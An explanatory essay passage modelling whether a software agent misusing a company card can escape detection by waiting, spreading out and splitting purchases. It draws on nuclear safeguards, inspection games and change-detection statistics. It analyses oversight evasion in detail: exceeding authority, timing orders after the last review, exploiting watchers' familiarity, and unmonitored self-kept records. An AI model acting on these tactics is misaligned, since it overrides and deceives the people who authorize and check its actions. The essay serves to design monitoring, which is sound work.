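Other countries did react in time. Two Italian Eurofighters escorted the plane and handed over to French Mirages, which escorted it to Geneva. But Switzerland's agreement with France lets French pilots escort a suspicious aircraft into Swiss airspace, not fire on it. The French pilots were in much the same position as a clerk who notices the fan order on the first day but has no authority to cancel it.

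The flight is good evidence about response times but poor evidence about outcomes, because the co-pilot wanted to land and give himself up. After landing, he climbed down a rope from the cockpit window, ran to the police and told them he was the hijacker. Swiss fighters would probably not have changed the outcome.

Switzerland has since shortened its response time by keeping two armed F/A-18s on standby around the clock. According to the Swiss Armed Forces' *Ready for air policing missions*, this arrangement has been in place since 31 December 2020, and the jets can deploy within 15 minutes. Under it, they could have deployed by 4:45, 77 minutes before the hijacked plane landed. Learning of the hijacking an hour sooner would probably not have helped in 2014, because the bases would still have been closed.

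### The chance of interruption

Schwartau's condition is either met or not, but a company cannot know in advance which, because it cannot know when somebody will notice the fan. In *EASI*, Bennett (1977) dealt with this uncertainty by calculating the probability that guards respond in time, using a method simple enough for a hand-held calculator. *EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's textbook, describes this as the probability that the guards receive an alarm while they still have enough time to respond. The calculation for a parcel is even simpler.

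Let λ be the detection rate and μ the response rate, both per day. Assume that both rates are constant and that the detection and response times are independent. Detection then takes 1/λ days on average, and a response takes 1/μ days on average. The parcel takes T days.

Suppose someone detects the order at time t. That leaves T − t days, and the chance that the response takes no longer than this is 1 − e<sup>−μ(T−t)</sup>. The probability density of detection at time t is λe<sup>−λt</sup>. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible t gives

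P(T) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> λe<sup>−λt</sup> (1 − e<sup>−μ(T−t)</sup>) dt

which works out as

P(T) = 1 − (μe<sup>−λT</sup> − λe<sup>−μT</sup>) / (μ − λ)

If the two rates are equal, this formula divides zero by zero, and the answer is 1 − (1 + λT)e<sup>−λT</sup> instead.

The table uses illustrative rates to compare four companies that differ in how attentive and how fast they are. An inattentive company has a detection rate of 0.001 per day, so it takes 1,000 days on average to notice the fan order. An attentive one has a rate of 0.5 per day and takes two days on average.

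| Company | Detection rate per day | Average response | Chance of interruption in 5 days | Delay needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive and slow | 0.001 | 30 days | 0.04% | 724 days |
| Inattentive and fast | 0.001 | 4 hours | 0.5% | 693 days |
| Attentive and slow | 0.5 | 30 days | 10% | 23 days |
| Attentive and fast | 0.5 | 4 hours | 91% | 1.6 days |

The inattentive and slow company stops about one fan in 2,500. Cutting its response time from 30 days to four hours hardly helps, because it almost never notices anything to respond to. Better attention alone raises the chance of stopping a fan to 10 percent, and the two improvements together raise it to 91 percent. The shipping delay is five days in all these cases, so the length of a delay is a poor predictor of how much protection it gives.

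Schwartau's condition, applied to the average times, sorts these companies correctly but leaves out the exceptions. The attentive and fast company needs 2.2 days on average, well under five, but 9 percent of fans still get through. The attentive and slow company needs 32 days on average and still stops one fan in ten.

If λ is zero, P(T) is zero for every T. This is premise 2 in algebraic form, since with no chance of detection, a five-year wait is no more likely to interrupt the plan than a five-day wait. The same is true if μ is zero, because then nobody ever acts.

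When both rates are low compared with 1/T, the chance that anyone notices during the wait is about λT. On average, detection comes halfway through and leaves T/2 days, in which the chance of completing a response is about μT/2. The formula is therefore close to λμT²/2, so doubling the delay roughly quadruples the protection. For the inattentive and slow company, a ten-day delay raises the chance of stopping a fan from 0.04 to 0.15 percent, which is still only about one in 670.

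Delay gives the attentive and fast company a lot of protection. The company would stop 34 percent of fans with next-day delivery, 91 percent with five-day delivery, and 99 percent with ten-day delivery. People who count shipping delays as protection are right about companies like this one. Premise 3 allows for such companies, so the argument against relying on shipping delays depends on how rare those companies are.

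### Testing the assumptions

The formula spreads detection evenly over the wait, but people look at a parcel only at certain points, such as the checkout, the warehouse and the front desk. At a detection rate of 0.5, the chance that someone notices the order within five days is 92 percent. If that whole chance came at checkout, a slow response would stop 14 percent of fans instead of 10, because every detection would leave the full five days to respond. If it came at the front desk on day 5, the company would stop none. Longer shipping also adds fewer opportunities to notice the order than the formula implies, since two more weeks in a container give the company more time to respond, but nobody looks at the order during that time.

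Human attention also fades. Garcia told Purvis that a person can watch up to four monitors for about 20 minutes before losing effectiveness.

Farhang and Grossklags collected data on computer break-ins, not purchases, that allow a rough test of whether the detection rate is constant. They used the 150 malware and hacking cases with an exact discovery time in a public database of breaches. Discovery took 198 days on average. At a constant rate with that average, 10 percent of victims would have discovered the breach within 20 days and 26 percent within 60. The actual figures were 23 and 33 percent, which implies a detection rate of about 1.3 percent a day for the first 20 days and 0.3 percent a day for the next 40.

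They also cite a report by the security company Damballa on 200,000 samples of malware. Antivirus software missed almost half of them on the day they arrived, and still missed 15 percent after 180 days. If it had kept catching half of the remaining samples every day, it would have reached 15 percent within three days. Detection probably slowed in both sets of data because the conspicuous attacks were found first, leaving the ones that are hard to find.

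If detection of purchases follows the same pattern, a short delay gives more protection than the long-run average suggests, because it covers the days when detection is most likely. The chance of detection within five days would be 2.5 percent at the average rate in the break-in data, and 6.4 percent at the rate for the first 20 days. The database contains only breaches that somebody found and made public, which biases both figures upward. Farhang and Grossklags also had to leave out reports that gave only a unit such as "minutes" or "hours", which biases the figures downward, and they suspect that one entry with a discovery time of six years is a mistake.

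A bigger problem with the table is that it assumes a constant response rate. Under that assumption, a response that takes 30 days on average sometimes takes only two or three, and the 10 percent for the attentive but slow company comes entirely from those quick responses. If the company instead reviews suspicious payments exactly 30 days after noticing them, it stops no fans. With a four-hour response, the result is 91 percent either way. Responses also stop at night and at weekends, as the Swiss air force's did.

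The assumption that detection and response are independent may be the least realistic, since a company that reads its card statements carefully probably also answers suspicious emails quickly. If half the companies in a group are attentive and fast and the other half are inattentive and slow, they stop 46 percent of fans on average. If attention and speed were unrelated, so that all four types in the table were equally common, the average would be 25 percent. If every attentive company were slow and every inattentive one fast, it would be 5 percent.

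That last pattern makes sense because a company that questions many purchases will have many innocent ones to clear, and the queue slows its response to the fan. According to Garcia, most alarms that security staff answer are nuisance alarms. Anderson writes in *Locks and Alarms* that an alarm is effectively defeated once the guards believe it has become unreliable.

A gap remains between the best and worst companies in the table under each of these corrections. The corrections matter most for the companies in between, where a five-day delay could easily give half or twice the stated protection, or none.

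### Stopping a planner and putting it off

The conclusion of the argument is about deterrence, so it depends on how the planner weighs its chances. Let V be the planner's gain if the plan succeeds, C its loss if someone catches it, and W the cost of waiting, which it pays in both cases. A planner that compares expected gains and losses goes ahead if

(1 − P)V > PC + W

or, put another way, if P is less than (V − W) / (V + C). The IAEA describes deterrence in similar terms. Potential attackers leave a site alone if they think that success is too unlikely, which corresponds to a high P, or that the risk to themselves is too great, which corresponds to a high C.

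Suppose the finished server is worth $3,000 to the agent, as before, and being caught would cost it the equivalent of $1,000. If waiting cost nothing, the agent would go ahead at any P below 75 percent. The five-day wait costs $24 at Claude and Gemini's discount rate, which lowers the limit only to 74 percent, and $183 at the human rate, which lowers it only to 70 percent. Delay can therefore deter this agent only by raising P, and of the four companies in the table, only the attentive and fast one has a P above the limit.

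But the P in this inequality is the planner's estimate, whereas the P in the table is the true chance. When the two differ, a safeguard may fail to deter a planner it later interrupts, or may deter one it would not have interrupted.

In the first case, the attentive and fast company reviews every order but never tells the agent. The agent assumes that nobody looks, sets P at zero and orders the fan. The company stops the order 91 percent of the time, but the review does not deter the agent, because an agent that doesn't know about the review has no reason to hold back.

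A hidden watcher can still deter others if its successes become known. Anderson describes Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's study of Lojack, a radio tag that owners hide in their cars so the police can find the cars if they are stolen. A thief cannot tell which cars have one. In towns where many cars do, the police catch thieves quickly and close the workshops that break up stolen cars for parts. Ayres and Levitt estimated that a motorist who pays about $100 a year for the tag saves other people $1,500 in car crime. This works because many thieves face the same hidden risk and can learn from each other's arrests. An agent making its first attempt at one company has no earlier cases to learn from, unless its notes or training include them.

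The company bluffs if it tells the agent that a person reviews every order when nobody does. If the agent believes this and puts P at 91 percent, it gives up on the fan. But the true chance of interruption is zero, so an agent that doubts the notice, or has never read it, gets its fan every time. Garcia makes a related complaint about cameras that firms install as a deterrent. A thief may see one and move on to the next building, but that "says nothing about the effectiveness of your security system".

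A company would find it hard to tell from experience whether it was deterring anyone. Sandia's slides call deterrence "impossible to measure", and the IAEA warns that a lack of attacks on a site does not prove that its defences deterred anyone. Similarly, six months without a suspicious order might mean that the agent feared the review, that it never wanted a server, or that it bought one and nobody noticed.

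How much a planner has to lose can affect his decision more than anything the company does about P. An employee who would lose a job worth $30,000 to him for buying parts on the company card should give up at any P above 9 percent. The attentive and slow company has a P of just under 10 percent, so even it would deter him if he knew the odds. A planner with nothing to lose has a C of zero and should go ahead at any P up to 99 percent.

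A software agent may be close to that extreme. The company can cancel its card or switch it off, but the agent loses something only if it values using the card later or continuing to run. If it values neither, it will order the fan even if the company tells it the exact odds, because a 9 percent chance of a $3,000 server is worth about $270 and the wait costs $24. The company then has to rely on interruption, and even if it is attentive and fast, about nine in every hundred fans will arrive.

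## Collecting ordinary items over months

Slow accumulation means collecting the parts of a plan in many separate purchases over a long time. It barely increases the time a planner loses to shipping. Its effect on the planner's risk is harder to determine, and most of the dispute about patience is about that effect. An agent that has to buy all 40 parts gives the company 180 days to notice and 40 separate orders to question, compared with five days for an agent that needs only a fan.

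### Delays that overlap and delays that add up

Shipping delays add up only when one order has to wait for another. Suppose the agent cannot choose a case until it has measured the main board, and cannot choose a power supply until it has the case. Those three orders form a chain, while the other 37 parts can be in transit at any time. An agent that orders as early as it can will have everything on day 15, because the longest chain has three orders and each takes five days. The time lost to shipping is

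D × T

where D is the number of orders in the longest chain and T is the shipping delay. If no part depends on another, D is 1 and all 40 parts can arrive on day 5. If each order must wait for the last, D is 40 and shipping alone takes 200 days.

Waiting for each parcel before placing the next order adds 195 days to a hurried agent's plan. It adds only 20 to a patient agent's plan, lengthening it from 180 days to 200, because the patient agent's orders are already about four and a half days apart.

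With three-week shipping, the plan takes 840 days rather than 196 if each order has to wait for the previous one to arrive. Long shipping delays can therefore be an obstacle to a plan with many dependent steps, even for a planner that doesn't mind waiting half a year.

### Forty small risks

Every order also carries some chance that a watcher will question it and stop the plan. If that chance is p for each of n independent orders, the IAEA handbook's formula for a series of checks simplifies to

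1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Chance per order | Over 10 orders | Over 40 orders | Orders needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 693 |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 69 |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 14 |

A watcher who catches only one in 20 orders for parts such as fans still stops the server about seven times out of eight, because the agent must order 40 parts and catching any one of those orders is enough to stop it.

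A slow response also matters less than it did for the single fan. A company that takes exactly 30 days to respond must start by day 150 of the 180-day plan, when the agent has already placed 34 of its 40 orders. At 1 percent per order, that company has a 29 percent chance of stopping the server, compared with 33 percent for one that responds at once.

### When splitting an order helps

Whether the agent should buy everything at once, as these figures seem to suggest, depends on what the company's checks react to. Suppose the company would question a single order for all 40 parts 30 percent of the time. Splitting it into 40 orders leaves the total risk at 30 percent if each small order has a 0.9 percent chance of being questioned. The total falls to 4 percent if that chance is 0.1 percent, and rises to 87 percent if it is 5 percent.

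If a manager checks only unusually large orders, a planner who splits a purchase into small ones may avoid notice with almost no risk, unless someone adds them together. Splitting is riskier when a clerk compares each delivery with a purchase request. The clerk can catch a fan as easily as a whole server, because nobody requested either, and 40 boxes give him 40 chances to notice.

A company worried about slow plans may gain more from a quick check on every order than from a careful check on the big ones. A clerk who catches only 2 percent of unrequested deliveries has a 55 percent chance of catching at least one of 40. If an agent instead bought the server in a single box, the same clerk would have only a 2 percent chance of catching the delivery.

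### Time for the watcher

Every day the planner waits is also a day in which somebody might notice, so a critic could argue that patience works against the planner. The interruption formula from the single-fan case shows how much this could matter. The four companies below have the same detection rates and response times as before.

| Company | One order, 5 days | Whole plan, 180 days |
|---|---|---|
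| Inattentive and slow | 0.04% | 14% |
| Inattentive and fast | 0.5% | 16% |
| Attentive and slow | 10% | 99.7% |
| Attentive and fast | 91% | Almost 100% |

Even the inattentive and slow company becomes about 350 times more likely to stop the agent. The biggest practical change is at the attentive and slow company, which let nine in ten fans through but would almost certainly stop the server.

This also affects deterrence. If the server is still worth $3,000 to the agent and being caught still costs it $1,000, a 180-day wait costs it about $670 at Claude and Gemini's discount rate. The agent should therefore give up if the chance of interruption is above 58 percent. Both attentive companies would deter it if it knew the odds, but neither inattentive company would. Only the faster attentive company could deter it from ordering the single fan.

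Spreading out its orders makes sense for the agent only if doing so is much less noticeable on any given day. Ordering everything on day 0 would leave the company only five days. The slow plan lasts 36 times as long, so with a constant detection rate it carries far more risk. For the inattentive and fast company, the detection rate during the five-day rush would have to be about 37 times the normal rate before rushing became as risky as going slowly. That is not absurd, given that the rush ends with 40 boxes on the front desk in one morning, but it is an assumption about what people notice, and the argument for slow accumulation depends on it.

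### When the early orders look ordinary

The critic's calculation gives the company the same chance of recognising the plan on each of the 180 days. On the first day, the company has only one order to look at. If that order looks ordinary, the extra months may help the company very little.

Suppose nobody could recognise the plan until the agent had ordered 30 of the 40 parts, around day 130. The company would then have 50 days to interrupt it instead of 180. The chance of interruption falls from 14 percent to 2.5 percent at the inattentive and slow company, and from 99.7 percent to 80 percent at the attentive and slow one. The reply to the critic is therefore strong when the company is inattentive but only moderately strong when it is attentive.

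How likely a clerk is to notice a problem depends on what is wrong with the orders. In the server example, the card is for office supplies, so each part breaks a rule by itself. The clerk can object to a fan because nobody requested one, without guessing that the agent is building a server. If the company had instead told the agent to buy computer parts for repairs, every order might be within the rules, and only the purpose or the total would be wrong. An attentive clerk could look at the first 20 orders and correctly find nothing to object to. Premise 4 of the argument, that no watcher is likely to notice items that look ordinary one by one, is much more likely to hold for this second agent.

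### Sudden and gradual losses

Nuclear inspectors have had to allow for both hurried and patient violators for decades. The IAEA checks that states keep their declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines abrupt diversion as the removal of a significant quantity in a single action. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a weapon. Protracted diversion reaches the same total through a series of small removals over one accounting period. Leonid Smirnov, a Russian plant employee, took material in much the same way, on a smaller scale, in 1992.

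To guard against abrupt diversion, the agency estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The estimate assumes a well-prepared violator that already has the necessary facilities, has tested its processes and has finished the other parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the resulting rule that the time to detection should roughly match the conversion time.

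The IAEA's 2001 glossary turned this into three goals for how quickly inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion: one month for the material that needed the least further work, three months for material that needed more, and a year for the rest. The agency could allow longer in a state where it had concluded there were no undeclared materials or activities. The 2022 edition describes detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available for detection.

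The agency excludes the time needed to transport material from the conversion time, so a shipping delay does not lengthen the interval between its inspections. A company that followed the same practice would base how often it checks its card on how quickly the agent could assemble a server once it had the parts.

The second feature is a weakness because if detection takes as long as conversion, no time is left to respond. The estimate excludes the time needed for transport and assembly, which provides some slack, but the agency does not count on it.

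None of these deadlines applies to protracted diversion. Inspectors have a separate goal for that, which is to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the accounting period. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, says this period is a year in most cases. He adds that the agency emphasizes this goal more than timeliness in practice, because its conclusions about diversion depend more on it. A patient diverter therefore faces a thorough annual check, but it may come months after the first removal.

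Experts have long disagreed about whether that is soon enough. *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) quotes the formal objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities", which covers both speed and quantity without ranking them. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that experts differed over how much timeliness safeguards needed, and over whether to spend effort on faster or more sensitive detection. It also noted that many member states were starting to care more about assurance that nothing was missing than about deterring violators through the risk of early detection.

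### One total or twelve

Sensitivity and speed conflict because of the way inspectors do the accounts. For each period they calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If nothing is missing and every measurement is perfect, the answer is zero. Measurement errors push it up or down, so inspectors raise an alarm only above some limit. Lowering that limit catches more real losses but also produces more false alarms.

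*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) treats this as a game between an inspector and a plant operator who may be diverting material. It assumes that anything less than the full amount is worthless to the operator. If the operator fixes his plan at the start and the time of detection doesn't matter, the inspector's best test adds up the losses for the whole year and ignores when they occurred.

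An office example shows why this test is so much better. Suppose a company counts its printer paper at the end of every month and knows its deliveries and usage exactly. Counting errors typically throw the monthly balance off by ten reams (one standard deviation). An employee takes home four reams a month. If the company tests each month separately, with limits that give an honest year a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has roughly a 15 percent chance of catching him during the year. If it tests the year's total with the same false alarm rate, the chance is more than 99 percent. He has taken 48 reams by then, but the annual balance is still typically off by only ten, because each count in between is both the end of one month and the start of the next, so its error cancels out.

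The drawback is that nobody raises an alarm before the end of December. In *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, Avenhaus (1984) had already given safeguards two aims, a high probability of detection and a short expected time to detection. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, a conference paper on tests that inspectors repeat throughout the year, notes that no procedure can be best at both.

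Avenhaus and Zamir quantify the conflict by adding a penalty for material that disappears early and goes undetected. They solved the game numerically for two accounting periods. Making this penalty 12 times as large, with the others fixed, halved the threshold at which the inspector raised an alarm in the first period. The chance of a false alarm rose from 15 to 20 percent, while the chance of missing a real diversion stayed close to 45 percent. The inspector therefore got earlier warnings mainly by accepting more false alarms. These numbers come from a small model with invented payoffs, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not measure it at any real plant.

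Inspectors can test for losses over many lengths of time instead of choosing one in advance. In *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982) treated abrupt and protracted diversion as the two ends of a range and tested every unbroken run of periods. Twelve monthly balances contain 78 such runs, from single months to the full year. Running so many tests increases the number of false alarms, but by less than one might expect, because the runs overlap heavily. In their simulations, a test of one fixed length did better if it happened to match the pattern of the losses, but an inspector would have to know that pattern beforehand to choose the right length.

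### Checks that keep missing

The 87 percent figure for 40 orders assumes that the orders are independent, but a real watcher who accepts the first fan may accept the second for the same reason. In *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries*, Sicherman describes a model for this problem, built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It estimates the chance that a nuclear site has discovered an employee's theft, given the time since the theft. "Late" detection comes too late to prevent the theft, but it can still help the site recover the material or stop further thefts.

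Sites repeat most of their checks, some daily, others monthly or yearly. For each check, the model uses site experts' estimates of the chance that it detects the loss the first time and the chance that it does so the second time if the first check missed it. Before a check is due, the model counts only part of its chance of detection, since the theft may have happened shortly before a scheduled inventory. If a company reviews its card statement every 30 days and each review has a 10 percent chance of recognising an improper order, the chance of detection during a fan's five days in transit is about 1.7 percent. The 180-day plan includes six reviews, which together have a 47 percent chance of detection if they are independent.

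After the first check, the model uses the formula

P(n) = 1 − e<sup>−(Hn)<sup>C</sup></sup>

where n is the number of checks so far, and H and C take whatever values reproduce the two estimates. If both estimates are 0.5, C is 1 and the checks behave as if they were independent. The chance of detection is then 0.5 after one check, 0.75 after two, 0.875 after three and 0.9375 after four. If the estimates are 0.5 and 0.1, C is about 0.2, and the third and fourth checks add even less than the second.

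Sicherman first considered keeping the later checks at 0.1. That would make detection practically certain after 60 daily checks, which people who ran such systems thought far too optimistic. With the formula, the chance of detection after 60 checks is about 80 percent. If a check were worthless after its second failure, the chance would stay at 55 percent forever.

In the server plan, suppose the clerk has a 5 percent chance of questioning the first order but only a 1 percent chance of questioning the second, because he has started to think of these parcels as normal. Sicherman's formula then gives about a 12 percent chance that he questions any of the 40 orders, instead of 87 percent. Familiarity therefore helps the patient planner more than any feature of the shipping does. Sicherman acknowledges that the trend can also go the other way, since a cover story may become less believable each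 time someone repeats it, and a clerk who barely notices one fan may well ask about the sixth.

A company can act on this without knowing which trend applies. Sicherman mentions rotating the people who take inventory and adding independent inventories, both of which have someone different check the site. His illustrative figures also give the daily check zero chance of catching an employee who is the only person carrying it out. The same would be true for a company whose only list of purchases was kept by the agent itself.

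### Waiting for the inspector to leave

A patient planner can also wait for the checks to end. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods and a violator may break the rules several times. The violator sees each inspection. The inspector discovers a violation only by inspecting in the same period, and discovery ends the game. The rewards can differ between violations, and the largest can be for the violation that completes the set, as the 40th part completes the server.

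The inspector should choose the periods at random, and the right odds do not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. A company can therefore set them without knowing whether the agent has bought no parts or 39. Suppose the company can run only one surprise review in six months, and the agent would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from a successful order. Von Stengel's solution gives each of the first five months a one-in-seven chance of the review and the last month a two-in-seven chance.

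If the inspector can commit to such a schedule and the violator knows it, the violator obeys the rules while any inspections remain. After the last one, it can break the rules in every remaining period without risk. If the agent sees the last review happen in February, it can start ordering in March, having lost only the time it spent waiting. The company can avoid this by keeping enough reviews in reserve that the agent can never be sure it has seen the last one.

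## What combined purchase records can reveal

The calculations so far used a fixed chance that each order would raise suspicion, regardless of its contents. Premise 4, that no watcher is likely to notice items that look ordinary one by one, holds for a watcher who sees only one order. Someone who sees all 40 may learn much more, depending on how the orders relate to one another and how many innocent buyers place similar ones.

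### What a check on one order misses

A hypothetical shop sells only computer cases and main boards, and each customer orders twice. Half the customers are repair workshops, which pick one of the two items at random and order it both times. The other half are building a computer, so they order one of each, starting with either at random. In both groups, cases make up half of the first orders and half of the second, so a single order gives even a well-trained clerk no information about which group the customer belongs to. A clerk who sees both orders can tell immediately, because only workshops order the same item twice.

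A more realistic example is an agent that has permission to buy computer parts for repairs and whose orders are all within the rules. But if those orders add up to 40 parts that fit together into one machine, they are an odd set of repairs. A workshop that repairs ten computers will probably buy several of the parts that break often, such as fans and drives, and rarely a computer case.

### The mosaic idea

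Intelligence agencies rely on the same effect, which American lawyers call the mosaic theory. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, described it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering that items of little use alone can become significant in combination. The US government has used the theory to withhold harmless-looking documents on the ground that an adversary could combine them with others. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observed that nobody disputes that information can be combined this way, but that the theory usually appears in court as an argument. Pozen objected that agencies used that argument in ways nobody could prove wrong. Someone monitoring purchases could make the same mistake, since almost any 40 orders will suggest some plan to a person looking for one.

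Judges later used the idea to protect people from the government instead. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington had to decide whether the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, covered the long-term tracking of a car. According to emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, the court repeated a remark from an old CIA case that facts "trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broad view. Judge Sentelle of the same court disagreed. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he argued that a driver has no expectation of privacy at any one point on a highway, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero".

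Sentelle's claim would be wrong if it were about information. At the shop with two products, a single order has no value as evidence, but two orders together settle the question. Sentelle was writing about legal expectations, however, which need not behave like information, so the shop example does not refute his legal claim.

If combined records reveal more than the individual records do, there should be some point at which they start to. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes an attempt by computer scientists and a law professor to find that point with machine learning. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar and well-known opponent of the theory, criticized the attempt. For purchases, a simpler calculation gives a rough answer.

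### Multiplying weak evidence

A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if a suspicion is true than if it is false. If fans make up 6 percent of the orders in plans like the agent's and 5 percent of ordinary repair orders, a fan has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the orders = odds before × L<sub>1</sub> × L<sub>2</sub> × … × L<sub>40</sub>

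where each L is the ratio for one order. The rule in this form requires the orders to be independent of one another, both in a suspect plan and in ordinary buying.

The table compares two watchers. The first monitors a large population of buyers, of whom about one in a million has such a plan. The second is a company that believes roughly one in 1,000 agents like its own would misuse the card.

| Ratio for each order | Combined ratio after 40 | Chance of a plan, from one in a million | Chance of a plan, from one in 1,000 |
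|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 45 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 1.2 | 1,500 | 0.15% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 11 million | 92% | 99.99% |

One order with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability that the buyer is guilty from one in a million to one and a half in a million, which is too small a change to act on. Forty such orders bring the odds of guilt to about 11 to 1. If the ratio is 1.2 per order, the combined ratio for forty orders is about 1,500, and a bank watching everyone would still be more than 99 percent sure that the buyer is innocent. A company watching its own agent would reach a 60 percent probability of guilt on the same orders because it started with a higher one. Premise 4 is therefore much weaker against the company than against the bank.

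The calculation also depends on what the watcher suspects. Purchase records can show that somebody is building a server, but not whether the company approved it. If managers approved 99 of every 100 servers that companies assemble this way, a watcher who is certain that the parts form a server still has only a 1 percent chance of having found misuse. The company can find out by asking the manager, but a bank or a seller has to ask the company first.

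### Orders that go together

Multiplying 40 ratios exaggerates the evidence when one order makes the next more likely for innocent reasons. Anybody who buys a motherboard soon needs memory, a processor and a cooler that fit it. Once the watcher has seen the order for the board, those three orders add little evidence.

If the agent's parts come in ten groups of four, and everyone who buys one part of a group buys the rest, the 40 orders amount to only ten independent pieces of evidence. At a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, the combined ratio is 58, rather than the 11 million that comes from treating all 40 orders as independent. The watcher who started at odds of one in a million ends at about one in 17,000, rather than about 11 to 1 in favor.

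Dependence between orders can also add evidence. With the cases and main boards, the link between the two orders is the only evidence. To use such a link, however, the watcher must know how innocent buyers' orders are related, which takes far more data than knowing how often they buy a fan. Without that data, the watcher should also distrust a large combined ratio.

### Raising an alarm before the last order

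Someone who waits until the fortieth and last order to analyze the records can stop only the last parcel. Statisticians have worked since the 1920s on how to raise an alarm as early as possible, originally to catch faults on production lines. Walter Shewhart proposed stopping the line whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). Applied to purchases, this method checks each order separately, and it is slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier measurements. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements.

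Page's test, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score. After each order, the watcher calculates

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + log L)

where L is the likelihood ratio of the new order and log is the natural logarithm. The watcher raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains why this works: log L is negative on average in ordinary times and positive on average after the change. Keeping the score from going below zero matters as well. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, points out that without this floor a long run of good results could hide a later deterioration.

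In the repair agent's case, the company's software could apply this method by marking an order as odd when no logged repair explains it. Because people forget to log repairs, 10 percent of honest orders are odd, compared with 50 percent of orders in a plan like the agent's. An odd order then adds log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to the score, and any other order subtracts 0.59. If an honest agent places one odd order and then three normal ones, its scores are 1.61, 1.02, 0.43 and 0. The dishonest agent's score rises by an average of 0.51 per order, which statisticians call the information per order.

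A threshold of log 10,000, or 9.2, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 honest orders between false alarms. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on how quickly any such test can work. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his research, calls this his seminal paper. When false alarms are rare, the average delay in the worst case cannot be much shorter than

log(orders between false alarms) / information per order

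and Page's test comes close to this limit.

| Information per order | Orders needed, one false alarm per 10,000 | Orders needed, one false alarm per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 184 | 276 |
| 0.23 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 28 |

If each order gives 0.5 units of information, the company typically raises the alarm at about the 18th of the 40 orders, around day 76, which leaves more than three months to respond. At 0.05 units per order, the server would be finished long before the average alarm. The software gives about that little information if odd orders make up 21 percent of the plan instead of half. The average alarm comes before the server is finished only if each order gives more than about 0.23 units, which happens when odd orders make up more than about 35 percent of the plan.

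The last column shows that a watcher with strong evidence needs only nine or ten more orders to make false alarms a hundred times rarer, while a watcher with weak evidence needs 92 more.

These averages assume that the test's designer knows what a plan looks like. A company that has never seen an agent build a server would have to estimate the 50 percent figure, and perhaps also how the purchases vary between suppliers and types of part. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound for this case, which adds (K/2) × log log of the false-alarm interval to the numerator, where K is the number of unknown quantities. With eight unknowns, the 18 orders become about 36, leaving out a constant that the bound does not specify. The alarm would still come shortly before the 40th order.

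Correlated orders are less of an obstacle here than they were to simple multiplication. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the formula still holds for dependent data as long as the average log-likelihood ratio settles to a constant over time, but that constant must reflect the dependence. If a company calculated 0.5 by treating its orders as independent, the true constant might be 0.05.

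### A thousand innocent buyers

An alarm at the threshold of 9.2 means a combined ratio of roughly 10,000. That is strong enough evidence against a company whose starting chance of guilt was one in 1,000, but if the starting chance was one in a million, the buyer is still 99 percent likely to be innocent.

If one of a bank's million customers has a plan, a test that always catches him and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others will produce about 1,001 alarms, about 1,000 of them false. For even half of the alarms to be genuine, the bank would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to one in a million.

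Something similar happened with the medical records of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor. A public inquiry confirmed that he had murdered 215 patients, mostly older women, over more than two decades. The individual deaths had seldom looked remarkable, but *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reported that a version of Page's test, applied to his patients' combined death records, could have raised an alarm at the end of 1985, about 13 years before his arrest. That calculation was made in hindsight, and nobody in 1985 had the data to make it.

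Researchers at Imperial College London then tried the method on 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999. Twelve exceeded the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. If a similar share of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales had exceeded the threshold, the authorities would have had about 300 to investigate. Spiegelhalter and Best concluded that such tests were feasible for screening if a cautious inquiry followed each alarm.

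England has run a system of this kind for hospitals since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes how it tracks deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and operations, with a threshold that gives each chart a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm over 12 months. Across 154 hospital trusts, that makes about 18,800 charts and roughly 19 false alarms a year, out of about 90 alerts in total. A later analysis, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, likewise estimated that chance alone could explain one alert in five.

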